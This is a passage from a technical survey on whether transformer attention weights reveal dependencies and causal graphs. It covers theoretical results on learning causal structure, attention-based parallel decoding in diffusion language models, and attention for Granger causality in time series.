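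Because the rule changes with each sequence, the model must estimate it from the sequence itself, which requires identifying each position's parent. Two attention layers are enough. In the first, every position attends to its parent and copies the parent's value. In the second, the last token attends to all positions whose parent has the same value as the last token, and averages the tokens at those positions. If the graph is a simple chain, the two layers form an induction head.

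Gradient descent finds the parents because attending to them improves the predictions. Suppose that position i starts to attend a little more to position j. Whenever the token at j equals the last token, the token at i then counts for more in the prediction. This helps if the token at i is a likelier continuation than usual. On average, the benefit is proportional to

g(i,j) = E[ Σ P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) · π(s′|s) / μ(s′) ] − 1

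where μ(s′) is how common the value s′ is overall, the sum runs over all pairs of values, and E averages over the transition rules. If j is the parent of i, then P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) is μ(s)π(s′|s), and g is exactly the χ²-mutual information between the two tokens:

Σ p(x,y)² / (p(x) p(y)) − 1

Like ordinary mutual information, it is zero only for independent variables.

The proof then uses the data processing inequality, by which information cannot increase as it passes along a chain. In a tree, any information an earlier token carries about token i must pass through i's parent, so no other earlier token can share more information with i than the parent does.

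Consider three neighbouring tokens in a long chain, each with the value 0 or 1. In half of the sequences a token copies its parent 90% of the time, and in the other half it takes the opposite value 90% of the time. For the third token, the calculation gives:

| Position to attend to | Agreement with third token, copying | Agreement with third token, flipping | χ²-information, given the rule | g |
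|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 82% | 82% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Second token (the parent) | 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Third token itself | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The parent has the largest g, so its attention score grows fastest. Someone who pooled all the sequences and calculated plain correlations would choose the wrong token, because across the two rules the second and third tokens agree exactly half the time and look independent, while the first and third still agree 82% of the time.

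The table also shows that g does not always equal the mutual information. It equals the χ²-information for the parent, but for other earlier tokens the proof gives only an upper limit. A head that followed the information itself would attend to its own position, but the variety of rules prevents this. If all sequences used copying, the same formula would give 0.51, 0.64 and 0.8 for the three rows, and the third token's own position would score highest. Nichani and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that, averaged over the rules, every value is equally likely to follow any other.

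At the end of training, a token with a parent puts nearly all of its attention on that parent, and the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the sequence length. In a sufficiently long sequence this happens whether the dependence is strong or weak, so the weights recover the graph but don't measure the strength of its links. If tokens copied or flipped their parents only 60% of the time, the ordinary mutual information given the rule would drop from 0.53 to 0.03 bits, but the weight would still approach 1.

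Tokens without a parent spread their attention evenly over all available positions. A reader of the heat map would have to know that these even rows mean no dependence. The direction of each link comes from the order of the tokens.

The theorem covers an attention-only transformer with most of its parameters fixed in advance. Training adjusts the first layer, then the second, using exact gradients of the average loss, as if there were unlimited data. Nichani and colleagues also trained two-layer attention-only models with all parameters free, and these learned the same solution on several graphs. The graph still had to be the same in every training sequence, so the first layer could learn it once and store it by position.

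### Nodes with several parents

Pairwise information no longer reliably identifies a token's parents once it has two. For example, if a token is the xor of two fair coin flips, it shares no information with either flip alone.

Less extreme cases fail too. Suppose that a token has two parents, A and B, which are independent fair coins, and that it copies A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise. Suppose also that A agrees with its own parent, G, 95% of the time. The token then agrees with A 95% of the time, with G about 90% and with B only 55%. Choosing the two most informative positions would select A and G and miss B.

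Nichani and colleagues constructed a transformer whose first-layer heads each attend to a different parent, for graphs where nodes can have several parents. Models they trained on three such graphs, with two or three parents per node, learned this arrangement. The researchers did not prove that training always produces it, because a proof would have to show how initially identical heads come to specialise in different parents.

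*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* obtains a proof by changing what the transformer optimises. Cheng and colleagues found that when two heads both maximise ordinary mutual information, they choose the same parent, which the paper calls head collapse. Their remedy gives each head a score of its own. With K heads and T positions, training maximises

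(1 / KT) Σ Ĩₗ(i,j) · aₗ(i,j)

over all heads l and pairs of positions, where aₗ(i,j) is the weight that position i gives to position j in head l. The score is

Ĩₗ(i,j) = E[ Σ P(sⱼ = s) πₗ(s′|s) log( P(sᵢ = s′, sⱼ = s) / (P(sᵢ = s′) P(sⱼ = s)) ) ]

Here πₗ(s′|s) is the probability that a child has the value s′ if its l-th parent has the value s, averaged over the other parents. If j is the l-th parent, the score is the ordinary mutual information. The score is lower for other positions, because their joint distribution with the child differs from that of a child and its l-th parent. Head 1 therefore selects the first parent, head 2 the second, and so on.

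The proof assumes that the order of the nodes is known, that every combination of values is possible, and that all nodes with parents have the same number of them and follow the same rule. An extension allows some nodes to have fewer parents. The parents must also differ in their individual effects, so that no two of the rules πₗ are the same. A noisy xor of two fair coins violates this condition, because knowing only one parent's value leaves the child equally likely to be 0 or 1. The scores must also be accurate to within a quarter of the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up.

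The new objective is much further from language modelling than masked training or next-token prediction. The attention weights in this model are functions of position alone, and the data affect them only through scores estimated beforehand. Each head then learns to put all its weight on the largest score in its row. This is a valid way to find the parents, but the statistical work is done in estimating the scores, and a program that picked the largest score in each row would return the same graph.

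In experiments with ten nodes, three values and two parents per node, the attention maps matched the true graph. Cheng and colleagues' proof that the heads find the correct parents covers only the score above, and they computed the attention map for that score from exact values rather than estimates. A χ² version of the score, which they estimated from samples, also recovered the graph, but the proof does not cover it.

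They also compared the method with standard algorithms on five datasets of 10,000 samples each. It recovered every link, as did hill climbing and A* search, and it was about 20 times faster than either. PC reached an F1 score of only 0.27, but the paper doesn't mention giving PC the known order of the nodes, as it does for hill climbing, A* and a third method.

### Inferring the graph from examples in the prompt

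Text has no fixed graph that a model could store by position, so it matters whether a transformer can work out the graph for each new input. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, reversed the earlier task by keeping the transition rule the same throughout training and giving every prompt a new random graph, in which each token after the first has one parent. A prompt contains several example sequences that follow the graph, and the model must predict the tokens of one more. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective induction Heads*, had already studied how transformers select causal structures in context, on a task that Wei and colleagues consider easier.

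If every earlier position is equally likely to be the parent at first, Bayes' rule gives

P(j is the parent of i | examples) ∝ Π π(xᵢ | xⱼ)

where the product runs over the examples. Wei and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can compute these probabilities as attention weights. Each head in the first layer fetches the tokens of one earlier example. The second layer adds up log π(xᵢ | xⱼ) over the examples for each candidate j, and the softmax converts the sums into probabilities.

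Suppose that tokens copy their parents 90% of the time and that a token has two candidate parents. In ten examples, it agreed with the first candidate nine times and with the second eight times. The odds in favor of the first are 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1, so the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The token may still depend strongly on the candidate with the smaller weight, which could be a grandparent that agrees with it 82% of the time. With 100 examples, the parent would typically be ahead by about eight agreements, and the odds would exceed 40 million to one, although the dependences would be the same.

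The trained models came close to this solution. During training, their error in choosing the parent fell toward that of the exact Bayesian method but stayed above it, and the learned parameters nearly matched log π, apart from shifts that the softmax cancels. Standard transformers with feed-forward networks learned the same attention patterns, so this result depends less on a special architecture than the others do.

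Only the second layer shows the graph. In the first layer, tokens attend to their counterparts in earlier examples, whatever the graph is. In Nichani and colleagues' model, the graph appears in the first layer, and the second layer matches values. A rule such as "read the last layer" would fail for their model but work for the other. The researchers knew which layer to read because they had worked out the whole computation.

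The match is also weaker for continuous data. Wei and colleagues tested vector tokens, each a rotated and shrunken copy of its parent plus Gaussian noise. The exact probabilities then depend on the squared length of each candidate parent's vector, which the simplified model's attention scores cannot include. The trained model performed about as well as the Bayesian method when given close to 20 examples, but noticeably worse when given only a few.

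Each word in a language depends on many others, and a prompt rarely contains ten sentences with the same graph and positions. These experiments show that attention can represent uncertainty about a graph when the task requires it, but not that a language model's attention does so on ordinary text.

### Attention on probabilistic programs

Wu and Goodman (2022), in *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, used a more realistic network but a much looser test. They fine-tuned the top six layers of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on probabilistic programs, short pieces of code that draw random variables and compute others from them. Each line of the text gave a variable's definition and its value in one run, and the model had to fill in hidden values. The training set for each program contained 10,000 runs.

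Wu and Goodman measured attention by hiding one value and averaging the last layer's weights over the words of each line. They examined three programs with known dependences. In one, y₁ and z₁ were independent Gaussian variables, y₂ was twice y₁, and z₂ was twice z₁. When the model filled in y₁, it attended mostly to the lines for y₁ and y₂ and little to those for z₁ and z₂. Wu and Goodman suggest that it attended to the line for y₁ itself because that line shows what kind of variable y₁ is.

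In another program, a coin flip z determined both a and b, and x and y were noisy copies of a and b. Given z, the pair a and x is independent of the pair b and y, and according to Wu and Goodman, the attention approximately separated the two pairs. In a strict table of conditional dependences, the row for a would contain only z, not x, because z alone determines a.

The last program was a collider, in which z was 1 if either of two independent coins, x and y, was 1. The weights for the hidden x were roughly uniform when both y and z were visible, and clearly uneven when only one was. One would expect some change with a collider.

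Wu and Goodman judged all of these patterns by eye and did not score how well the attention matched the graph. Name matching is a simpler explanation for some of the patterns. The line that defines y₂ contains the name y₁, so the graph is already written in the input, and a model that only attends to lines with matching names would produce much the same heat map for the first program. Showing the model the values without the definitions would help separate learned dependence from name matching.

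## Attention as a test of independence in diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, often more than one blank at a time. Several groups now use attention weights in full-sized models of this kind as a test of independence, to help decide which blanks are safe to fill together. When the test is wrong, the model produces bad text.

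Rules based on attention speed up generation, but it is much less clear that they work because attention measures dependence. The argument for that explanation has gaps, and papers report gains over the same kind of baseline for rules based on opposite interpretations of attention.

### Why filling blanks together requires independence

At each step, the network makes one forward pass and outputs a separate probability distribution for every blank. A procedure called the decoder then chooses which blanks to fill and draws a word for each from its distribution. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, give the example of two blanks that should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the decoder draws the two words separately, half of the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one blank and running the network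 again before filling the other avoids the error but requires another forward pass.

The conditional total correlation measures this loss exactly:

C(S|c) = Σ H(Yᵢ|c) − H(Y_S|c)

Here S is the set of blanks, c is the visible text, and Y_S stands for the words in all the blanks together. The sum runs over the blanks in S. C is zero exactly when the blanks are independent given c. For two blanks, C is their conditional mutual information (CMI) given c, which in the example is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

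Choosing the most likely word for each blank, instead of drawing one at random, can still produce words that don't go together. Suppose the model gives "New York" a probability of 0.4, and "Kansas City" and "Oklahoma City" 0.3 each. The most likely first word is "New" and the most likely second word is "City", but "New City" has a probability of zero.

Most decoders rely on confidence, the probability of the most likely word. Fast-dLLM, for example, fills every blank whose confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. If two blanks pass, their most likely words occur together with a probability of at least 0.8, however strongly the blanks depend on each other. But the rule also holds back uncertain blanks that are independent of each other, such as the answers to two unrelated questions. An independence test could let the decoder fill those together. Calculating the conditional mutual information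 (CMI) for every pair would take far too many passes through the model, but the first pass already produces an attention matrix.

### How DAPD chooses which blanks to fill

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, which stands for dependency-aware parallel decoding, average the attention weights over all heads and the last 30% of layers. They then give each pair of blanks the score

sᵢⱼ = ½ (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)

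and link the pairs that score above a threshold τ. They treat the result as a Markov random field, a conditional independence graph like the one that the couplings of a Potts model form.

DAPD then looks for a set of blanks with no links among them. It adds up each blank's scores, multiplies the sum by the blank's confidence, and ranks the blanks by the result. Going down the list, it keeps every blank that has no link to those it has already kept. It fills the kept blanks, runs the network again, and builds a new graph. Well-connected blanks come first because filling them removes the most links from later graphs. Once fewer than half of the blanks remain, DAPD also uses the 0.9 confidence threshold.

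Suppose four blanks have equal confidence. The scores are 0.20 between blanks 1 and 2, 0.15 between 2 and 3, 0.12 between 3 and 4, and 0.01 for every other pair. With τ = 0.05, the graph is the chain 1–2–3–4. Blank 2 has the highest total score, so DAPD keeps it, skips its neighbors 3 and 1, and keeps 4. It fills 2 and 4 in this step and can probably fill 1 and 3 in the next, for a total of two passes instead of four.

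### A test on data with a known graph

Kim and colleagues tested the scores on artificial sequences of nine positions. Five are random digits X₁ to X₅, each 0, 1 or 2. The other four are sums of neighbouring digits:

Yᵢ = (Xᵢ + Xᵢ₊₁) mod 3

Each sum links three positions to each other, so the true graph has 12 links among 36 pairs. Two neighbouring digits are independent until their sum is known, but they count as linked because the graph conditions on all the other positions. Kim and colleagues trained 30 small eight-layer diffusion models on such data and filled in the positions one at a time. At each step, they compared the scores from the last two layers with the true graph.

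A linked pair scored higher than an unlinked pair 92.8% of the time (an AUC of 0.928), and the average score of linked pairs was 2.204 times that of unlinked pairs. The order violation rate, the share of all pairs of blanks in which the scores reversed the order of two blanks with different numbers of links, was 0.04. Random scores would give about 0.25 at the first step, because only half of the pairs differ in their number of links.

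The choice of layers mattered. The AUC was 0.87 with all eight layers and 0.73 with only the first.

This is good evidence that attention between blanks can carry information about dependence. Even at the first step, when all nine positions were blank, the AUC was 0.923. However, the graph was the same in every sequence, so a model could learn once which positions are linked, much as factored attention does for proteins. In ordinary text, the positions a blank depends on change from sentence to sentence. Unlinked pairs also received nearly half as much attention as linked ones, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a threshold that recovers the exact links.

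### Does a low weight on a blank imply independence?

Kim and colleagues argue that if position i gives position j very little attention, then j contributes little to the prediction at i. Revealing the word at j should therefore leave that prediction unchanged.

However, the weight was computed in a pass where j was still blank. A position's key depends on its content, so revealing the word changes the key and can change the weight. Suppose the blank's exponentiated score is 1 and those of all other positions sum to 99, so the blank's weight is 0.01. If revealing the word raises the score by 5, the exponentiated score becomes about 148 and the weight rises to 148 / 247 ≈ 0.60. For example, a head that links verbs to their subjects may give little weight to a blank but much more to "pictures" once the word is there.

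A blank contains no information about its word beyond what the visible text already provides. In principle, a network could therefore ignore all blanks and still make the same predictions. Every DAPD score would then be zero and the decoder would fill every blank at once, although "New" and "York" would depend on each other as strongly as before. The predictions determine the dependence but not the attention between blanks, so whether attention matches dependence in a given network is an empirical question.

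Attention and dependence probably agreed in the synthetic test because queries and keys depend partly on position. The models had learned to attend from a sum to its two digits when those digits were visible, and some of that attention pattern would carry over to passes in which the digits were blank. Language models have similar patterns for nearby words, but less should carry over when a word's partner depends on the words themselves.

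In *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing*, Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) argue for the stronger claim that revealing a set of words leaves the prediction at position i unchanged if and only if i gives the set negligible attention in all layers and heads. The "only if" part fails because a large attention weight can have a small effect, for instance when value vectors are nearly equal. The "if" part leaves out indirect influence, since i can attend to a visible word that itself attends to a revealed one. For this part, Azangulov and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the internal vectors of visible words change little from step to step.

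They also plotted last-layer attention against the measured change in the prediction. Of the evidence on large models discussed here, this is the closest to a direct check. But the plot includes only words that had already passed the paper's independence test, which selects for small changes. It therefore cannot show whether low attention would have identified these words among all the candidates.

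### Unlinked blanks can still depend on each other

Even a perfect graph would not be enough to determine which blanks the decoder can safely fill together. A missing link means that two blanks are independent given all the other positions, including those still blank, but filling them together is safe only if they are independent given the visible text alone.

In the chain 1–2–3–4, DAPD filled blanks 2 and 4 while 3 was still unknown. If blanks 2, 3 and 4 behave like the three sites in the earlier Potts chain, blanks 2 and 4 share 0.32 bits of mutual information, although they would be independent if 3 were known.

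Kim and colleagues concede this point. The chosen blanks are guaranteed to be jointly independent only if no path of links connects them, but DAPD only rules out direct links. They accept this weaker condition because the strict one takes a lot of computation to check and would leave very small sets of blanks to fill. They also say that dependence through indirect paths alone is negligible in natural language, but they don't report measuring it.

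Their own artificial data show how this can go wrong. Suppose a prompt supplies the four sums and leaves the five digits blank. Any one digit then determines all the others, but the true graph links only neighbours. Given a perfect graph and equal confidence at every blank, DAPD would fill either the second and fourth digits together, or the first, third and fifth. If it drew the second and fourth at random, they would be incompatible two times out of three. The test could not reveal this error because it scored only the graph, not sequences DAPD generated from it.

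The opposite error, treating independent positions as dependent, only slows decoding. When all nine positions are blank, the five digits are independent and a decoder could safely fill them in one step. DAPD would take more than one step because the true graph links neighbouring digits.

### Accuracy and speed on LLaDA and Dream

Kim and colleagues tested DAPD on two open diffusion models, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion. The tasks were programming (HumanEval, MBPP), mathematics (GSM8K, Math500) and following instructions (IFEval). They compared it with Fast-dLLM and with KLASS, which also requires a blank's prediction to be stable from one step to the next. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent and the average number of steps:

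| Model and task | Fast-dLLM | KLASS | DAPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 37.2 (92.1) | 37.8 (149.4) | 36.6 (45.2) |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 20.6 (41.5) | 26.0 (53.9) | 40.4 (37.6) |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 76.8 (72.8) | 75.6 (93.9) | 71.7 (48.9) |
| LLaDA, Math500 | 28.0 (95.6) | 26.4 (118.6) | 29.0 (58.8) |
| LLaDA, IFEval | 58.3 (100.0) | 58.4 (139.0) | 62.0 (50.1) |
| Dream, HumanEval | 43.3 (112.2) | 59.8 (133.3) | 42.1 (111.6) |
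| Dream, MBPP | 30.6 (67.7) | 34.4 (60.8) | 46.4 (49.3) |
| Dream, GSM8K | 47.7 (90.2) | 45.1 (154.4) | 56.0 (69.5) |
| Dream, Math500 | 17.5 (158.7) | 13.0 (204.2) | 25.4 (59.7) |
| Dream, IFEval | 18.2 (53.2) | 7.1 (132.1) | 39.2 (90.0) |

DAPD needed the fewest steps in nine of the ten rows and was the most accurate in seven. Needing fewer steps also made generation faster. On HumanEval with LLaDA, DAPD produced 106 tokens per second, compared with 51 for Fast-dLLM.

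DAPD's gains in speed are more convincing than its gains in accuracy. On LLaDA, the other decoders filled the text in four consecutive blocks, because without blocks they tended to end it too early. When Kim and colleagues removed the blocks and prevented early endings, three confidence-based decoders scored between 40.4% and 41.4% on MBPP, matching DAPD, but needed 105 to 177 steps.

The clearest test of independence used a prompt with five unrelated trivia questions. DAPD worked on all five answers at once and needed 66 steps, compared with 124 for Fast-dLLM and 256 for filling one blank at a time. All three methods were about 52% accurate. A good independence test should produce this result, but a rule that only kept the chosen blanks far apart might achieve something similar, and the comparison doesn't include one.

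DAPD had mixed results on ParallelBench, a benchmark with strong dependences between words. When LLaDA built sentences from given words, DAPD scored 88.2 and took fewer steps than Fast-dLLM, which scored 78.2. On small Sudoku and Latin square puzzles, where one wrong combination invalidates the solution, DAPD scored 27.3, below all three confidence-based decoders (28.6 to 30.1).

Kim and colleagues also chose the thresholds by model and task. During decoding, τ rose from 0.01 to 0.05 for LLaDA on mathematics and from 0.1 to 0.5 for Dream on IFEval. A score of 0.07 would therefore count as a link in the first case and as independence in the second, so the score has no fixed meaning as a measure of dependence.

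### DOS and Attn-Sampler

*DOS* (Zhou, Hu and Huang, 2026) also chooses blanks by attention, but it adds up the attention that each blank gives to the visible words. It first fills the blanks with the highest totals, since their predictions should rely most on known text. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so these blanks also give the least attention to other blanks. DAPD instead starts with the blanks that exchange the most attention with other blanks. Among blanks predicted with equal confidence, one that attends mainly to other blanks would therefore tend to be filled early in DAPD and late in DOS.

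DOS does not test whether two blanks depend on each other. In the "New York" example, both blanks could attend only to the visible text, and DOS would put both at the top of its list.

The main results for DOS come from filling one blank at a time. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 31.7% with a confidence rule to 84.3% with DOS on LLaDA, and from 31.1% to 80.2% on Dream. Because this procedure never treats blanks as independent, the gains show that the order of filling matters but don't show that attention detects independence. The early endings that Kim and colleagues describe probably lowered the confidence rule's accuracy on LLaDA.

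In *Attention-Based Sampler for Diffusion Language Models*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) rank blanks by the attention they receive, which is the sum of a column of the attention matrix. Their argument for this method, Attn-Sampler, compares two predictions of each word, one given all the other words and one given only those that the decoder has already filled in. For a transformer with one layer, they prove that the total gap between the two, in log-probability, is at most

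constant · Σ A(i,j)

where the sum runs over all pairs in which the decoder fills j after i. In other words, attention to words that are still missing does the damage, so the decoder should fill the most attended positions first. To get from this bound to column sums, they assume that the attention matrix stays the same throughout a block. They also assume that each position receives the same average attention from earlier positions as from all positions.

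The first of these assumptions does not allow for the change in attention weights that revealing a word can cause. The objective is also puzzling, because if a model's predictions all fit one joint distribution, the chain rule gives a text the same probability whatever order its words are revealed in. A good order can raise this probability only where the model's predictions are inconsistent with each other.

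For parallel decoding, Attn-Sampler fills the confident blanks that receive more attention than any unconfident one. It never compares the chosen blanks with each other, so its rule isn't an independence test either. On LLaDA-1.5, Attn-Sampler averaged 52.8% accuracy over four tasks, compared with 51.0% for the confidence rule. On Fast-dLLM v2, a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 57.7% and 54.7%.

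DAPD, DOS and Attn-Sampler use different parts of the attention matrix and sometimes select opposite blanks to fill, yet all three report better results than confidence-based rules. A gain in accuracy or speed is therefore weak evidence that a particular attention score measures dependence.

### Measuring dependence through predictions

Other decoders measure how the predictions change. PUNT, a method by Azangulov and colleagues, does this directly. It draws a tentative word for every blank and ranks the blanks by confidence. Then it reveals the words in the more confident half and runs the network again. If the KL divergence between the old and new predictions for a blank in the other half exceeds a threshold, PUNT drops that blank from the current step. It repeats this within each half, then within each quarter, and so on. A single pass can handle all the groups of one size, so m blanks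 take about log₂ m extra passes, or eight for 256 blanks.

To limit computation, PUNT tests the effect of only the words it has drawn, not every possible word. It also assumes that if a group of words has no effect on a blank, no part of the group does. Two words whose effects on a prediction cancel out would violate this assumption, and the error would matter if PUNT later dropped one of them.

PUNT did best on long texts. On IFEval it was up to 16% more accurate than the other decoders, including one that fills a single blank at a time. On short programming and mathematics tasks it did about as well as the others for the same number of passes, because its independence tests use up much of the saving in passes from larger steps.

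Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, train a small extra network, DEMASK, to predict the influence of one blank on another:

D(i,j) = E[ TV( p(Yᵢ | yⱼ, c), p(Yᵢ | c) ) ]

This is the average change in the prediction at i, in total variation distance, when a word drawn from the model appears at j. The predictor reads the last layer's internal vectors and computes

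σ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where q and k are newly learned queries and keys, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula has almost the same form as attention, with two differences. The entries of a row don't compete for a fixed total, and training fits them to measured influence. Ringel and colleagues needed about 500,000 partly masked texts for this, with one pass per blank to measure its effect on the others. The whole process took about five hours on eight H200 processors.

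DEMASK starts with the leftmost blank and adds blanks with high-confidence predictions one at a time, always choosing the one that depends least on those already chosen. It stops before the running total of D exceeds a limit τ. Ringel and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between filling these blanks together and filling them one after another is then at most τ. With their setting of 0.04, the two procedures could be matched so that they give different words in at most 4% of cases. This bound applies to each step, and the errors can add up, so after 25 steps the bounds sum to 1 and no longer guarantee anything.

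The proof requires the true values of D, not predicted ones. It also assumes that several words together never influence a blank more than the sum of their separate influences. In tests on Dream with random groups of up to six blanks, this assumption failed in fewer than 6% of cases.

On Dream, DEMASK ran 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as filling one blank at a time, with similar or better accuracy. It scored 82.8% on GSM8K, which Ringel and colleagues had also used to choose the settings, compared with 81.2% for filling one blank at a time. Dream with DAPD scored only 56.0% on the same benchmark. But Ringel and colleagues changed how every decoder in their comparison handles the end of a text, and such details can evidently affect accuracy more than how a decoder measures dependence. The published scores therefore don't show whether DAPD or DEMASK is more accurate.

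*Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models* (Wang, Sharma and Li, 2026) trains a predictor on the model's own CMI between pairs of blanks, rather than on total variation. Calculating the exact values takes 730 passes for a Sudoku with 81 cells and nine digits. A language model's vocabulary would require far too many, and the paper tests the method only on Sudokus and proteins. On 1,000 hard Sudokus, the method solved 63.6% with an average of 15.2 passes, while filling one cell at a time solved 61.6% with 53.9. The difference in accuracy could be chance. With about ten passes, the method solved 56.2%, compared with 51.2% for a decoder based on entropy.

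DEMASK and the CMI predictor both condition only on the visible text, as a decoder needs. When the four sums are visible, exact values of D or the CMI would show that the second and fourth digits depend on each other. The true graph used by Kim and colleagues does not show this dependence. But pairwise measures can miss dependences among three blanks. When two neighbouring digits and their sum are all blank, any two of the three are independent, so exact pairwise values would allow a decoder to fill all three at once. The three values would then break the rule two times out of three. The true graph would prevent this, and so would PUNT, which would reveal two of the blanks together and test the third.

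| Method | What it measures | Passes per step with m blanks | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPD | Attention between blanks | 1 | None |
| DOS | Attention from a blank to visible words | 1 | None |
| Attn-Sampler | Attention that a blank receives | 1 | None |
| PUNT | Change in predictions after revealing words | About 1 + log₂ m | None |
| DEMASK | Predicted influence of one blank on another | 1 | On measured influence |
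| CMI predictor | Predicted CMI of two blanks | 1 | On exact CMI |

### How much dependence is visible without attention

A decoder already has a probability distribution for each blank on its own, called a marginal, so an attention score is useful only if it adds information to the marginals. In theory, marginals cannot determine the dependence between blanks. Asadov and colleagues compare four independent fair coins with four coins that always show exactly two heads. Each coin on its own is fair in both cases, but the total correlation is 0 in the first and 4 − log₂ 6 ≈ 1.4 bits in the second. A rule that uses only marginals cannot distinguish the two cases.

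Marginals do set an upper limit on the total correlation:

C ≤ Σ H(Yᵢ|c) − max H(Yᵢ|c)

If at most one blank is uncertain, the limit is zero and filling all of them together is safe.

To see how far actual models stay below this limit, Asadov and colleagues estimated C for groups of four adjacent blanks in English prose and Python code. They tested base and instruction-trained versions of LLaDA and Dream-Coder, a version of Dream for programming. They revealed each group one word at a time in 64 random orders and added up the remaining uncertainty. In three of the four models, C was typically about half the limit. The best predictor that used only marginals was off by 0.74 to 1.17 bits and explained 75 to 90% of the variation in C. In the instruction-trained Dream-Coder, it explained only 26 to 40%.

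Among rules based on the marginals, those that averaged or summed over the group tracked C better in all 24 comparisons than those that used only the value for the least certain blank. Yet decoders with a confidence threshold in effect judge a group by its least certain blank.

The typical error is about one bit, which is the entire loss in the "New York" example, so a better signal could still help. But marginals explain so much that an attention score could easily look informative just because it is related to confidence. A fair test would have to show that attention improves the prediction of C once the marginals are known. Asadov and colleagues did not score any attention-based rule, and they studied adjacent blanks, whereas DAPD tends to choose blanks that are far apart.

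They point out that LLaDA predicts the word at position p from that position's own output, but Dream predicts it from the output at position p − 1. Reading Dream's predictions at the wrong position inflated one of their measures of inconsistency by a factor of 14 to 41. The same offset affects attention. In Dream's attention matrix, row p − 1 forms the prediction for blank p, while the blank itself is in column p. A score that pairs row p with column p would therefore mix up two different words.

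The models' predictions also don't always fit a single joint distribution, so the amount of dependence can vary with the order in which a decoder fills the blanks. For the instruction-trained Dream-Coder on prose, the estimate of C was 4.4 to 5.6 bits below the measured penalty for filling the blanks together.

None of these papers compares attention scores with the CMI on the same model. Kim and colleagues compare attention with a known graph in small models, while DEMASK and the CMI predictor are trained on measured dependence that is not compared with attention. Ringel and colleagues have already measured the influence between pairs of blanks in hundreds of thousands of texts with Dream, one of the two models on which Kim and colleagues tested DAPD. Calculating DAPD's attention scores for the same texts would show how well the scores rank those pairs by influence, and whether they still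 help once confidence is taken into account.

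## Do dependencies read from attention match causes in the world?

A decoder can fill in blanks using only the dependencies between words, but treating a disease or changing an economy requires knowing what causes what. Inferring causes from dependencies requires the faithfulness assumption, a way to rule out or account for unmeasured confounders, and a way to determine the direction of each link, usually from the order of events or by intervening.

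Time series record the order of events, and some cell biology experiments include interventions, so both allow fairer tests of attention than ordinary text does. In these tests, attention weights alone have mostly been a poor guide to causes. The methods that do well use attention to make predictions or suggest candidates, but identify the causal links by other means.

### Granger causality

The usual definition of cause in time series is that of the economist Clive Granger. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if the past of X helps to predict Y beyond what the past of Y, and of any other measured series, already predicts. Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality*, measure this by

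index = ln( σ²_without / σ²_with )

where the two variances are those of the prediction errors without and with the past of X. If X is useless, the variances are equal and the index is zero.

Time order gives each link a direction, but it doesn't remove confounding. Suppose a hidden variable H takes a new random value with variance 1 every day. X equals H from one day earlier, and Y equals H from two days earlier plus noise of variance 1. X has no effect on Y. Yesterday's X equals the value of H that affects Y today, so knowing X reduces the error variance in predicting Y from 2 to 1, and the index is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The past of Y doesn't help to predict X, so the test wrongly reports a one-way influence from X to Y. If H were measured and included, the index would drop to zero.

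### Attention as a list of candidates

In 2019 Nauta, Bucur and Seifert published TCDF, which looks for causes using a convolutional network with attention. *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies TCDF's rule for choosing a threshold to a transformer. It uses attention only to find candidate links, then uses a separate test to select which of them to keep.

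Transformers for time series usually treat each point in time as a token. Liu and colleagues instead treat each whole series as a token, so an attention weight relates two series. They also replace the softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. For scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the softmax gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, whereas sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Liu and colleagues add up the weights for each pair of series during training and keep the pairs with the highest totals as candidates.

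To check a candidate, they shuffle its values in time and run the trained network again without retraining it. If the prediction of the target gets much worse, they accept the link. These are the F1 scores on four datasets with known graphs, compared with TCDF, with PCMCI (which adapts the PC algorithm to time series) and with DYNOTEARS (which searches for a graph by continuous optimisation):

| Data | Inverted attention | PCMCI | TCDF | DYNOTEARS |
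|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled Hénon maps (a chaotic system) | 0.857 | 0.799 | 0.737 | 0.752 |
| Finance, 25 series | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.387 | 0.467 |
| Lorenz-96 model of the atmosphere | 0.769 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.698 |
| Simulated brain scans | 0.837 | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.489 |

The new method leads on all four, but its lead depends on the number of attention heads. Liu and colleagues varied this number, apparently on the brain scans, since the result for their default of eight heads matches the brain-scan result. With 2, 4 or 16 heads, the F1 score was between 0.74 and 0.79, slightly below PCMCI.

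It is also unclear how much the attention weights contribute. Switching from sparsemax to softmax lowered precision, but Liu and colleagues did not score the candidates before the shuffling test, or run that test on every pair. Ten series have only 90 ordered pairs, and shuffling needs no retraining, so testing all of them would take little compute. If testing every pair worked just as well, the list of candidates would be unnecessary.

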